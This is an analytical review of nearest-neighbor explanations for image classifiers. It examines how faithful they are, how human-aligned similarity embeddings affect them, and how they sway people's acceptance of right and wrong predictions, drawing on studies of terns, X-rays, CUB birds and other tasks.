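Many systems use an ordinary classifier and search for neighbors in its last layer. Liu and colleagues describe a common version that searches only training examples with the predicted label. They consider these neighbors faithful because the neighbors come from the classifier's own embedding.

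The tern example shows that this isn't enough. A gets the most similar Caspian Tern and B gets the most similar Elegant Tern. With 100 training photographs, each neighbor is typically about 1 away from the input on a scale of 100, so both look very much like it. Neither indicates that the classifier used *v*, or that it would give the opposite label to a photograph that looks the same.

Searching all the training photographs would expose the conflict, since about half the neighbors would have the other label. Dodge reports a real case from earlier work on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The system justified its predictions by counting people in the training data with identical features. In 16% of test cases, fewer than half of those people had the predicted label, so the explanation contradicted the prediction, which was useful information.

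Neighbors in the classifier's layer show how the layer organizes the training data. For instance, they can show that it groups birds by background, but not that the classifier used the background for this label. To get closer to how the classifier chose the label, a developer could multiply each number in the embedding by the classifier's weight for it before computing distances. In the example, *u* would have a weight of zero, so it would no longer affect the distances. The neighbors of A would then all have the same *v* but could have any pose, color or background, so most people would find them baffling even though they would reflect how the classifier works.

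### Neighbors from a separate metric

Liu and colleagues' warning about persuasion applies to systems that use a classifier to predict the label and a separate human-aligned metric, such as DreamSim, to find the neighbors.

The retrieved neighbors can't explain the classifier's prediction. Suppose a program picks a species at random and then uses DreamSim to find the training photograph of that species most similar to the input photograph. The match may look convincing even though the program picked the species without using the input. Replacing the classifier with a different one that gives the same label would also leave the neighbor unchanged.

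The neighbors can still be evidence about whether the label is correct. If the program randomly picks "albatross" for a tern, even the most similar albatross will probably look unlike the tern. If the metric searches every species, the neighbors' own labels are also evidence. For the ibex mislabeled as a parachute, the metric might return several correctly labeled wild goats, which would give the viewer a good reason to reject the label but wouldn't explain the mistake.

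The claim about persuasion therefore depends on how the system describes the photographs it displays. A statement that the photographs look similar and that experts gave them these labels could be true and useful, but a statement that the classifier chose its label because of them would be false. The risk of persuasion is greatest when the system shows only examples with the predicted label and presents them as the classifier's reasons, especially if the classes look alike. For example, the most similar photograph of an Elegant Tern may make that label look convincing for almost any Caspian Tern.

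Liu and colleagues train one embedding for both classification and human similarity. This removes the mismatch between two embeddings, but not the one between the distances and the final layer. Their training rewards correct labels and human-like distances, and the embedding in the tern example already has both. They found that people made better decisions with neighbors from the jointly trained embedding, but this doesn't establish that the neighbors showed how the model decided.

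### Testing whether the examples are faithful

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) proposes several minimal requirements for retrieved examples. One of them, the identical subclass test, merges the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two, such as animals and vehicles, and trains a classifier on only the two broad labels. For each correctly classified test image, the researchers then check whether the most similar training image comes from the same original class. If the test image is a cat, the most similar training image should also be a cat. If it is a frog, the explanation would be that the cat is an animal because a similar-looking frog is an animal, which the paper calls nonsensical.

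The test can catch poor similarity measures, but it doesn't measure only faithfulness. A classifier that only has to recognize animals may treat cats and frogs almost identically, so a frog could be a faithful neighbor of a cat. The match looks nonsensical because people care about a difference that the classifier doesn't need for its task.

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that don't depend on what looks sensible. Let *f*(*x*) be the predicted label for input *x*, and let *x′* be another input drawn at random from some group. Both measures are the probability that the two labels match:

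P(f(x′) = f(x))

Consistency is measured over the group of all inputs that get the same explanation as *x*. Suppose one training photograph is the nearest neighbor of ten inputs, and the classifier labels seven of them "Caspian Tern" and three "Elegant Tern". Consistency is 70% for each of the seven and 30% for each of the three, and the average over all ten is 58%.

The group for sufficiency contains every input to which the explanation applies, even if the system would explain some of them differently. For explanations that use neighbors, Dasgupta and colleagues suggest including every input within a chosen distance of the photograph shown. Sufficiency is then the share of those inputs that get the same label as *x*. The table gives both measures for the tern example, using a distance of 1.

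| How the system picks the example | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest photograph with any label | about 50% | about 50% |
| Nearest photograph with the predicted label | 100% | about 50% |
| Random photograph with the predicted label | 100% | about 50% |
| Nearest with the predicted label, after multiplying by the classifier's weights | 100% | 100% |

If the system searches only photographs with the predicted label, consistency is always perfect, even if the system picks the photograph at random, because every input that gets a particular Caspian Tern as its explanation must have the label "Caspian Tern". Sufficiency isn't automatically perfect, because it also counts similar inputs that got the other label.

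However, sufficiency depends on how close photographs must be to count as similar. If the limit is a distance of 0.01, all similar photographs must have the same *v*, and sufficiency rises to 100%. But only about one new photograph in 10,000 would be that close to a given example, so the explanation would apply to almost no new photographs.

The last row shows another limitation. The weighting puts all photographs with the same label at the same point, so the system could show any of them. The explanation gets perfect scores, but the viewer learns nothing from it beyond the label. Consistency and sufficiency measure how well an explanation predicts the label, so simply repeating the label would also score perfectly.

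Sufficiency would probably be most useful to people if it used human similarity as the distance. It would then measure how often photographs that look like the example get the same label, as a viewer would naturally assume they do. A developer could estimate this by collecting human judgments or by using a human-aligned metric. Higher agreement between the metric and human judgments would make the metric's estimate more accurate.

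The result would apply only to the kind of images tested. Dasgupta and colleagues give the example that an explanation for an animal classifier that ignores marsupials may be acceptable in North America but not in Australia. Likewise, a classifier that relies on water could have high sufficiency on ordinary tern photographs but fail on photographs of the same species on sand. Testing sufficiency therefore requires the same deliberately varied images as testing agreement.

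### Whether convincing examples are better examples

Researchers disagree about how much credit an explanation should get for seeming reasonable to people. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude this judgment from any test of faithfulness. Dasgupta and colleagues think an explanation should make sense to its user, but they treat that as a separate requirement and set it aside because it is hard to define. Liu and colleagues build it into their method.

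These positions are partly compatible. A viewer can't learn much from the baffling neighbors in the weighted search, however faithful they are. But this shows only that an example must be understandable, a weaker requirement than looking as similar as possible. An example that looks wrong, like the parachutes beside the ibex, can be easy to understand and very informative.

Making neighbors more convincing can also make it harder for viewers to spot wrong labels. Suppose a classifier is right 85% of the time, and viewers find the neighbors convincing for 80% of its correct labels and 30% of its wrong ones. A label with convincing neighbors is then right about 94% of the time. Now suppose a human-aligned metric finds better matches, and viewers find the neighbors convincing for 95% of correct labels and 90% of wrong ones. A label with convincing neighbors is then right only about 86% of the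 time, barely above the classifier's overall 85%.

In this example, the neighbors look better for both correct and wrong labels, but the gap between the two has shrunk from 50 percentage points to 5. Closer agreement could also widen the gap if it improved the neighbors of correct labels more than those of wrong ones. An agreement score can't show which has happened because calculating it doesn't involve checking whether any prediction is right.

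## Experiments that vary agreement and measure understanding

Researchers could test whether closer agreement helps viewers by training two embeddings that differ only in how closely they match human similarity judgments. Each group of viewers would see neighbors from one embedding, and the researchers would then test what the viewers understand about the predictions. Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their jointly trained embedding, but they tested whether people could classify images, not whether they understood the classifier.

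### One embedding for labels and similarity

They started with a ResNet-18 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, then trained it on labels and human choices together. The choices came from 2AFC trials. If d⁺ is the distance from the reference to the candidate the person chose and d⁻ is the distance to the other one, then

loss = λ × Σ −ln p(correct label) + (1 − λ) × Σ max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 1)

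where the first sum covers the labeled images and the second covers the trials. The second part works like DreamSim's hinge loss, with a margin of 1. With λ at 1, the network learns only from labels, which gives an ordinary classifier's embedding. With λ at 0, it learns only from human choices and can't classify anything. Liu and colleagues set λ at 0.5 for their human-aligned embedding.

To compare embeddings, Liu and colleagues showed people a test image with one training image from each of two classes and asked which class the test image belonged to, without showing them the classifier's prediction. They chose the training images in two ways. The neutral method shows the nearest image from each class. The persuasive method shows the nearest image from the predicted class and the image in the other class that is farthest from the test image. They don't recommend the persuasive method for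 real use, but included it as another check on whether an embedding's distances match what people see.

### Simulated viewers

Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues ran the test on 2,000 drawings of insects from two fictional species. An insect belongs to one species if its head and body are both medium-sized, and to the other if not. Tail length and texture also vary but don't affect the species. A simulated viewer judged similarity with a weighted distance over these four features and picked the species of whichever example was closer.

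Changing the weights changes how well the viewer's sense of similarity suits the task. Liu and colleagues measured this by how often the viewer would be right if it gave each insect the label of the insect it found most similar. They then trained embeddings on 40,000 of each viewer's similarity choices, with and without labels. In the filtered version, they first removed every choice in which the viewer had preferred a candidate of the wrong species to one of the reference's own species. The table gives the viewers' accuracy with neutral examples.

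| Features the viewer compares | Viewer's own accuracy | Labels only | Choices only | Both, filtered | Both, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only tail and texture | 50% | 75.3% | 56.8% | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| All but one relevant feature | 80% | 89.9% | 77.5% | 90.1% | 80.1% |
| All, but one relevant feature very little | 92% | 89.7% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 88.0% |
| All four equally | 100% | 92.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

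The last column shows that an embedding can agree more closely with a viewer's judgments and still leave the viewer less accurate. The viewer in the second row preferred the unfiltered embedding's same-species neighbors to the ordinary embedding's 90% of the time, yet its accuracy was almost ten points lower with the unfiltered embedding. An embedding that copies all of a viewer's judgments also copies its mistakes. For example, if the viewer overlooks body size, the nearest insect of the wrong species can look like an excellent match.

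The first row shows that correct answers don't require understanding. This viewer compares only tails and textures, which carry no information about the species, but it was right 75.9% of the time with the filtered embedding. The accuracy above chance must come from how the system chose the examples. The embedding separates the two species, so the example from the right species presumably tended to match the insect's tail and texture better. With persuasive examples, the viewer was right every time, even though it ignored both features that determine the label.

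Liu and colleagues also checked whether similarity choices help only because they repeat the labels. For the viewer in the third row, they replaced the choices with artificial ones in which the candidate of the reference's species was always chosen. Accuracy fell to 72.3%, compared with 89.7% for the ordinary embedding. When they instead kept only real choices between two candidates of the same species, which contain no information about the labels, accuracy was 96.0%. In this simulation, the benefit therefore came from fine similarity judgments and not from extra information about categories. The gLocal work lacked this kind of control, although the viewers here were simulated.

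### Butterflies, moths and chest X-rays

For the experiments with people, Liu and colleagues used 200 photographs of butterflies and moths and 3,166 chest X-rays, half of which showed pneumonia. Eighty online workers each made 50 similarity choices about the insects (4,000 in total), and another 100 each made 20 choices about the X-rays (2,000 in total). The X-ray workers had no medical training, but they read a short introduction and had to correctly answer a question about where to look.

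Other workers then classified test images with the help of examples. As a baseline, some saw a random training image from each class.

| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral, ordinary embedding | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral, human-aligned embedding | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, ordinary embedding | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, human-aligned embedding | 97.8% | 90.0% |

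With neutral examples, the human-aligned embedding raised accuracy by 34.8 points on the insects and 15.3 points on the X-rays. These effects are too large to be explained by chance differences between the groups of workers. The ordinary embedding's neighbors were no better than random examples on the X-rays and much worse on the insects. Nobody classified the images without examples, so it is unclear whether random examples helped or distracted people.

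It is much less clear that closer agreement caused the improvement. For the insects, Liu and colleagues asked 30 people which of the two embeddings' same-class neighbors looked more like the test image. The participants chose the human-aligned embedding's neighbor only 53.2% of the time, where no difference would give 50%. On X-rays the figure was 51.6%, not significantly different from 50%.

The embeddings also differed little when Liu and colleagues tested them on human choices held out from training. On insects, the human-aligned embedding agreed with people 70.7% of the time and the ordinary one 63.1%. LPIPS agreed with them only about 55% of the time, which supports the earlier point that a perceptual metric needs testing on the images it will be used for. On X-rays, different versions of the human-aligned embedding scored between 56.1% and 60.2%, and ordinary ones scored 57.1% and 58.8%.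 These figures come from a table in the paper's appendix, but the text beside it gives 72.2% for the best human-aligned version, so one of the two must be wrong. If the table is right, the experiment raised people's accuracy on X-rays without raising agreement much.

Such a small gain in the resemblance of same-class neighbors can hardly explain a 34.8-point gain in accuracy. People's choices also depended on the wrong-class example, and the human-aligned embedding may have picked ones that were easier to rule out. Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the wrong-class examples, but they did compare them using a network trained only on the human choices to simulate a person. The network scored the human-aligned embedding's wrong-class examples as more similar to the test image 97.5% of the time, which should have made the task harder.

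The simulated person scored 87.5% with each of the two embeddings that people later used for the insects. Either the network was a poor model of human similarity judgments or people were relying on something besides similarity.

The length of the embeddings is another possible cause. For the insects, the human-aligned embedding had 50 numbers and the ordinary one had 512. Liu and colleagues chose these lengths because each suited its embedding, but shortening the ordinary embedding to 50 numbers lowered the simulated person's accuracy from 87.5% to 67.5%. The insect test also used only 40 photographs and one trained network of each kind, so a different network trained the same way might have picked quite different examples. The statistical tests account for differences between workers but not between trained networks.

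The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training on people's choices can produce more useful examples, at least for laypeople choosing between two classes. A fairer test of agreement would use several embeddings of the same length whose agreement with human judgments rises in steps, and have people compare the examples from both classes.

### When the prediction is wrong

The classifiers were about 97% accurate, with a single error on the 40 insect photographs (97.5%). People also never saw the predicted label, so they couldn't accept or reject it. For both reasons, the results can't show whether human-aligned neighbors make people rely too much on wrong predictions.

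This omission matters because the persuasive method steers viewers toward the classifier's prediction even when it is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels a healthy X-ray as pneumonia. The system then shows the pneumonia scan most like it and the healthy scan least like it, so a viewer who picks the more similar scan will probably choose pneumonia. The better the embedding's distances match human similarity judgments, the more reliably this happens. Liu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that the method may lead to over-reliance.

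A rough calculation shows how much the 90.0% score on X-rays depends on the classifier. If the classifier is right 97% of the time and viewers choose the label that the examples favor 92.5% of the time, viewers are right in

0.97 × 0.925 + 0.03 × 0.075 = 0.90

or 90% of cases. If the classifier were right only 70% of the time and viewers followed the examples just as often, their accuracy would fall to 67%, about the same as with random examples. On the wrong predictions, they would be right only 7.5% of the time.

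Neutral examples don't reverse in this way, because the method ignores the predicted label and always shows the closest match from each class. They can still mislead if a healthy scan lies among the pneumonia scans in the embedding, because its nearest healthy neighbor may be a poor match. But the viewer still sees the example from the correct class that is closest in the embedding.

The workers' lack of expertise limits the results in another way. Liu and colleagues note that laypeople may judge medical images by superficial features and miss the important ones. An embedding trained on their choices would then place scans close together because they share, say, a similar body outline. Liu and colleagues expect their method to help experts too, but they haven't tested this.

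A later study did include wrong predictions, but it varied how typical the neighbors were instead of how well an embedding agreed with people. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) found that 98 people judging digits in an unfamiliar script were better at spotting wrong labels when they saw typical members of the predicted class, even though these were farther from the input than the usual nearest neighbors.

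### Teachers and learners

Liu's two embeddings differed in more than their agreement with people. In *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Machine Teaching*, Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) varied agreement directly. Computer programs taught categories to 480 people by revealing the labels of a few items on a grid, and the people then labeled the rest. Some grids had 36 blank cells, so position was the only clue. Others had 49 drawings of dinosaurs, with similar ones placed close together. The categories were either the four quadrants of the grid or its columns.

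Each program revealed one item per category, the one closest to the category's center. To lower a program's agreement with people, the researchers swapped items in the program's copy of the grid, so that an item at the center of a category in that copy might be at the edge on the grid that people saw. They measured agreement as the correlation between the distances on the two grids, which is a form of RSA.

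This matters, for example, in a row of six cells where cells 1 to 3 belong to category A and cells 4 to 6 to category B. A program that agrees with the learner reveals the labels of cells 2 and 5. A learner who gives each remaining cell the label of the nearest revealed one then gets them all right. A program with a scrambled row might reveal cells 1 and 4. Both revealed labels are correct, but cell 3 is closer to cell 4 than to cell 1, so the learner wrongly puts it in category B.

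People generally learned more from programs with higher agreement. An increase of 0.1 in agreement went with a gain in accuracy of about 2.1 percentage points on the blank grids and 1.4 on the dinosaurs. The correlation between agreement and accuracy on the blank grids was 0.91 for quadrants and 0.59 for columns. On the dinosaurs, it was 0.52 for quadrants and 0.86 for columns. Each correlation comes from only six levels of agreement, with 20 people at each, and only the 0.91 and the 0.86 were statistically significant.

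Factors other than similarity also affected learning. When the categories were columns, many people didn't label items by the nearest revealed example. Some filled the grid with regular tilings instead, and Sucholutsky and colleagues suspect that people don't expect categories to form columns. People who see a neighbor-based explanation may also have expectations that outweigh how similar the photographs look.

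The researchers also argue that high agreement can make up for a teacher's mistakes. In their comparison, a program with an agreement of 0.8 that was wrong about 40% of the labels did about as well as a perfectly accurate one with an agreement of 0.3. But no participant saw a wrong label. The researchers changed some of the true labels after the experiment and rescored people's answers. This shows how mismatched labels would affect the scores, but not whether people would notice a wrong label or trust it.

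The experiment supports a causal claim that Liu's can't, because the researchers controlled agreement themselves. But they compared the programs' grids with the displayed grid, not with each person's similarity judgments. They also measured how well people learned categories. Someone could learn to recognize Caspian Terns from well-chosen photographs and still not know why a particular classifier confuses them with Elegant Terns.

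### Understanding a network's features

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested more directly whether people understand what a network responds to. They studied features instead of neighbors, in six vision transformers. Two had learned from labels, and the other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models, large networks trained for general use.

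The researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract thousands of features from each network. They trained a simple classifier on each network, ran it on 559 photographs, and selected the three features that contributed most to each label. The test therefore covered features that affected predictions, whereas the features that make two neighbors similar may not affect them.

Participants saw a computer-generated image and nine photographs that all strongly activated a feature, along with heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. Some then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected to find the feature. Others described the feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed the quality checks.

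Earlier studies had asked people to choose which of two new images activated a feature. Colin and colleagues avoided this design because people could apparently work out the answer by elimination. When the team replaced the informative photographs in such a test with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and 53.6% for another. Liu's participants also chose between two options, so they may have reached some of their correct answers by elimination.

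To score a click, let *p* be the share of the new photograph's heatmap with lower activity than the clicked point, and let *m* be the same share for the heatmap's average activity. Then

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a point of average activity scores 0.5, which counts as chance. If *m* is 0.7 and *p* is 0.85, the score is 0.75. The table gives each network's median score, multiplied by 100, and people's average confidence in their descriptions.

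| Network | Locating features | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 86.0 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained on labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 3.68 |

Colin and colleagues then compared these scores with each network's agreement with people. Agreement on THINGS, which reflects coarse similarity, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how well people located the features. Agreement on NIGHTS, which reflects finer differences in appearance, had a correlation of −0.41, which was not significant. The two measures of how well people described the features gave similar results. On Levels, coarse agreement had a correlation of 0.71 and fine agreement had a correlation of 0.20, but neither was significant.

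One possible explanation is that people find a feature easier to understand if it groups things into familiar categories. For example, a feature that responds to birds is easier to find in a new photograph than one that responds to a mixture of feathers, fences and gravel.

But six networks is a small sample. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with true correlations from about 0.1 to 0.98 for THINGS and from about −0.9 to 0.6 for NIGHTS. These ranges overlap, so the study doesn't establish that coarse agreement matters more than fine agreement.

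The main part of the paper also reports 27 correlations between properties of the networks and people's understanding, without correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results on average at the usual 5% level. Six were significant, three involving THINGS and three involving how concentrated a feature's activity is within an image. Because the three measures of understanding were closely related, each set of three is close to a single finding. The THINGS result has a *p*-value of 0.036 and wouldn't be significant under a strict correction, which would require a value below about 0.002.

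Concentrated activity was the stronger predictor, correlating at 0.91 with how well people located features. Networks with more concentrated features may also happen to agree better with people on THINGS, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that six networks are too few to separate the two explanations. The ranking of the networks also changed somewhat when they scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.71 with the original, and SigLIP replaced DINOv2 in last place.

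Even if the THINGS result holds up, it applies only indirectly to neighbor-based explanations. Participants saw nine photographs that shared one feature, along with heatmaps showing where to look. A viewer who is shown five similar terns as neighbors has to guess what they share. Telling terns apart also depends on fine-grained similarity, for which the study found no link with understanding.

People rated their confidence highest for DINOv2, although they were worst at locating its features and their descriptions of them varied the most from person to person. The differences in confidence were small, at most 0.3 points on the five-point scale. But across the six networks, confidence had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with how well people's descriptions fit the photographs, so asking people whether they understand an explanation is a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

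## How neighbors affect acceptance of right and wrong predictions

In an accept-or-reject task, a person sees an image, a predicted label and usually an explanation, then says whether the label is correct. The researchers know which labels are wrong, so they can count cases of over-reliance, where a person accepts a wrong prediction. The people who classified butterflies and X-rays for Liu and colleagues did a different task, in which they never saw the classifier's prediction.

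Overall accuracy, the share of labels that a viewer judges correctly, can hide over-reliance. Suppose half the labels are wrong. One viewer accepts 90% of the right labels and 70% of the wrong ones, while another accepts 50% of the right labels and 30% of the wrong ones. Both judge 60% of the labels correctly, but the first accepts more than twice as many wrong ones. Accuracy also depends on how often the classifier errs. A viewer who accepts every label scores 50% here but would score 95% with a classifier that is right 95% of the time.

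### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, replaces the single accuracy figure with two measures. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right predictions from wrong ones, and bias is how readily the person accepts predictions, right or wrong.

The theory assumes that each label gives the viewer an impression of how well it fits the image. Right labels make a stronger impression on average, but some wrong labels look better than some right ones. The viewer accepts every label whose impression passes a certain threshold. If *H* is the share of right labels accepted and *F* is the share of wrong labels accepted, then

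sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity is zero if the viewer accepts right and wrong labels equally often. Bias is zero if the viewer favors neither accepting nor rejecting labels, and negative if the viewer leans toward accepting them. The *d′* used earlier to compare families of networks also measures how far apart two groups are, but it uses similarity scores instead of people's decisions.

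### Nearest neighbors compared with none

In their 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues used this task with the bird photographs from CUB. They recruited people online, screened them with a short test, and assigned about 60 to each kind of explanation. Each person judged 30 labels, and about half of all the labels were wrong. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence and, before each trial, six photographs of the predicted species. So even the group without neighbors had examples for comparison, though not ones chosen for their similarity to the input.

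The group without neighbors accepted 89.87% of the right labels and 58.78% of the wrong ones. The *z* values are 1.27 and 0.22, so

d′ = 1.27 − 0.22 = 1.05

c = −(1.27 + 0.22) / 2 = −0.75

People could tell right labels from wrong ones to some extent, but they leaned strongly toward accepting.

Another group saw up to five nearest neighbors from the predicted species. Two more groups saw neighbors from a system that takes the 50 nearest photographs and re-ranks them by comparing small patches of each with patches of the input. One of these groups also saw boxes around the five pairs of patches the system had matched. Some acceptance rates in the table were calculated from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate, assuming that exactly half the labels were wrong.

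| What people saw | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No neighbors | 89.9% | 58.8% | 65.5% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Nearest neighbors | 96.3% | 66.8% | 64.8% | 1.35 | −1.11 |
| Re-ranked neighbors | 92.7% | 61.2% | 65.7% | 1.17 | −0.87 |
| Re-ranked neighbors with boxes | 86.0% | 46.6% | 69.7% | 1.17 | −0.50 |

Nearest neighbors made people accept more wrong labels, which is the main evidence that neighbors mislead people. The most common mistake in this group was accepting "Western Gull" for a California Gull (21 times), followed by accepting "Caspian Tern" for an Elegant Tern (13 times).

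The neighbors also raised the acceptance rate for right labels by about six percentage points. Accuracy barely changed, but the estimated sensitivity rose from 1.05 to 1.35. This suggests that the neighbors helped people tell right labels from wrong ones, but that a stronger tendency to accept labels canceled the benefit. With a sensitivity of 1.35 and no bias, people would have judged about 75% of the labels correctly.

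This estimate may be unreliable because sensitivity is hard to measure when people accept almost every right label. The groups also judged different photographs, labeled by different classifiers, so the wrong labels may have been easier to spot in one group than in another.

Adding boxes to the re-ranked neighbors raised accuracy by four points but did not change sensitivity. The boxes apparently made people more skeptical of all labels, which raises accuracy when half the labels are wrong. A second system that matched patches differently showed nearly the same pattern, with sensitivities of 1.04 with boxes and 1.09 without. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the boxes were useful, but they also suggest that boxes on background or uninformative patches may have lowered people's confidence in the label.

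In this study, people shown nearest neighbors accepted 66.78% of wrong bird labels. The figure usually quoted for wrong labels is 81.5%, which Nguyen and colleagues repeat in *PCNN*, their later paper on correcting a classifier with neighbors. In the original results, 81.53% is the acceptance rate for all labels, right and wrong together.

### Familiar objects and uncertain predictions

The 2022 study also tested ImageNet photographs, which mostly show objects people already know. Accuracy was 81.56% without neighbors and 75.76% with nearest neighbors. People accepted about 29% of wrong labels without neighbors and 44% with them, as calculated from the overall acceptance rates. A person who can recognize a tow truck doesn't need examples to reject the label "cab", so neighbors can add little information, but they may make a wrong label more believable.

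*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reported the opposite result in an earlier experiment. People judged labels better with nearest neighbors than with either no explanation or heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the label. The experiment had about 30 people per method and used the same classifier for every kind of explanation, so different predictions can't explain its result as easily as they could explain the 2022 result.

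The two experiments also differ in how faithful the neighbors were. In 2021, the researchers looked up neighbors after an ordinary classifier had made its prediction, whereas in 2022 the neighbors came from the vote that produced the prediction. The less faithful neighbors appeared to help people more, but the comparison is too indirect to show that faithfulness is harmful.

In practice, people may only need to check the predictions that a classifier is unsure about. When eight or fewer of the 20 voting neighbors supported a bird label, people shown the nearest neighbors judged 50.85% of the labels correctly, which is close to chance. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how accurate a team would be if the nearest-neighbor system decided the confident cases and people decided the rest. On birds, where people most needed help, the team scored 86.66%, slightly below the 87.40% reported for the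 system alone. On ImageNet, where people knew the objects, the team scored 87.24%, compared with 85.95% for the system alone.

### Examples from several likely classes

If all five photographs show Caspian Terns, someone who has never heard of an Elegant Tern has little reason to consider one.

In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues showed one group the five nearest photographs from the predicted species and another group the nearest photograph from each of the five most likely species. Both groups judged whether the top label was correct. The 60 participants were volunteers from the researchers' university, 33 in the first group and 27 in the second, and each judged 30 labels.

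| | Five examples of the predicted species | One example from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 77.72% | 50.69% |
| Accuracy on wrong labels | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Sensitivity | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Bias | −1.05 | −0.43 |

The paper also reports that acceptance of all labels fell from 85.15% to 64.81%, though the rates in the table work out to about 84.0% and 65.3%.

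Showing examples from several species greatly reduced over-reliance, probably because the correct species is usually among those shown. The underlying classifier ranked the correct species among its five most likely for 97.48% of the test photographs, including about 82% of those it mislabeled. A viewer can then notice, for example, that the bird looks more like the Elegant Tern in the second photograph than the Caspian Tern in the first.

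However, the gain in accuracy overstates how much better people became at telling right labels from wrong ones. The group with examples from one species happened to see more wrong labels (525 of 990), which lowered its score. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, the two groups would have scored 56.6% and 64.5%, a gap of about 8 points instead of 10. If sensitivity had stayed at 0.58 and only the bias had changed, accuracy would still have risen to about 60.4%. So roughly half the gain comes from people accepting fewer labels of either kind.

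The rise in sensitivity is also uncertain. If we treat every response as independent, the increase of 0.24 has a standard error of about 0.14, so it could be due to chance. The change in bias is much too large to be due to chance.

It is also unclear which part of the change mattered. The second group saw other species, but also saw only one photograph of the predicted species instead of five. People might have become more skeptical because they saw less evidence for the label. A third group shown one photograph of the predicted species and no other species would separate the two explanations.

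### When most predictions are right

Half the labels in each bird study were wrong, but the system in the *PCNN* experiment was right on 88.59% of the full test set. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 ordinary predictions if people accepted right and wrong labels at the same rates as in the experiment.

| | Five examples of the predicted species | One example from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
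| Wrong labels accepted | 89 | 58 |
| Right labels rejected | 80 | 179 |
| Accuracy | 83.2% | 76.3% |

People shown examples from several species would catch 31 more errors than the other group but reject 99 more correct labels, so their overall accuracy would be lower. Both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every label, who would score 88.6%. The group shown several species would be more accurate than the other only if the classifier were right less than about 71% of the time.

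People might accept more labels once they noticed that errors were rare, so these numbers are only a guide. Whether the extra rejections are worthwhile also depends on how serious a mistake is. If rejecting a label just means that a specialist takes a second look, 99 unnecessary checks may be acceptable to catch 31 wrong diagnoses, but they probably aren't to catch 31 wrong labels on vacation photographs.

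A developer can't choose between two explanations by comparing accuracy in an experiment where half the predictions are wrong. Separate acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions are more useful, because the developer can combine them with the classifier's real error rate and the harm each kind of mistake does.

### Neighbors that reveal earlier mistakes

Some of the strongest evidence that neighbors help comes from a small study without images. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to judge either whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or which of five professions an online biography described. Participants first answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again while thinking aloud, this time with a model's prediction and an explanation. The model was right on 10 of the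 16.

For half the questions, the explanation showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. For the other half, it showed how much each feature, such as age or a particular word, contributed to the prediction. The table adds up the results for both tasks.

| Explanation | Correct when the model was right (of 130) | Correct when the model was wrong (of 78) |
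|---|---|---|
| Two neighbors | 88 alone, 114 with help | 38 alone, 34 with help |
| Feature contributions | 95 alone, 114 with help | 31 alone, 16 with help |

Feature contributions and neighbors both helped people benefit from right predictions. But when the model was wrong, people who saw feature contributions gave up about half their correct answers, while those who saw neighbors gave up very few. With neighbors, people were right 71.1% of the time on incomes and 71.2% on biographies, better than either the model or people alone. Copying the neighbors' true answers would have given only 63% and 60%.

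The model's displayed mistakes on neighbors seem to have been especially useful. The model was wrong in 78 cases. In 23 of these, it had also been wrong about both neighbors, and people reached the correct answer in 20 of the 23. In the other 55, they were correct only 14 times. The model was never wrong about both neighbors when its prediction for the new case was right, so in this set of questions, two mistakes reliably indicated a wrong prediction.

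People also learned about the task from the neighbors. One participant noticed that a biography and both of its neighbors mentioned sophisticated art venues, and correctly concluded that the person was a professor, not a teacher. Participants also checked whether the neighbors were comparable, for example by asking whether a difference in education mattered at a certain age.

Neighbors could mislead people here too. When the model was wrong but had been right about both neighbors, people reached the correct answer in only 9 of 33 cases, although these questions may also have been harder.

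Chen and colleagues describe their numbers as exploratory. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. Nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of the neighbors from the effect of the prediction alone. Chen and colleagues also note that earlier research was mixed. Wang and Yin found that examples were worse than feature explanations at helping people decide when to rely on a model, while other studies found that examples helped people detect errors.

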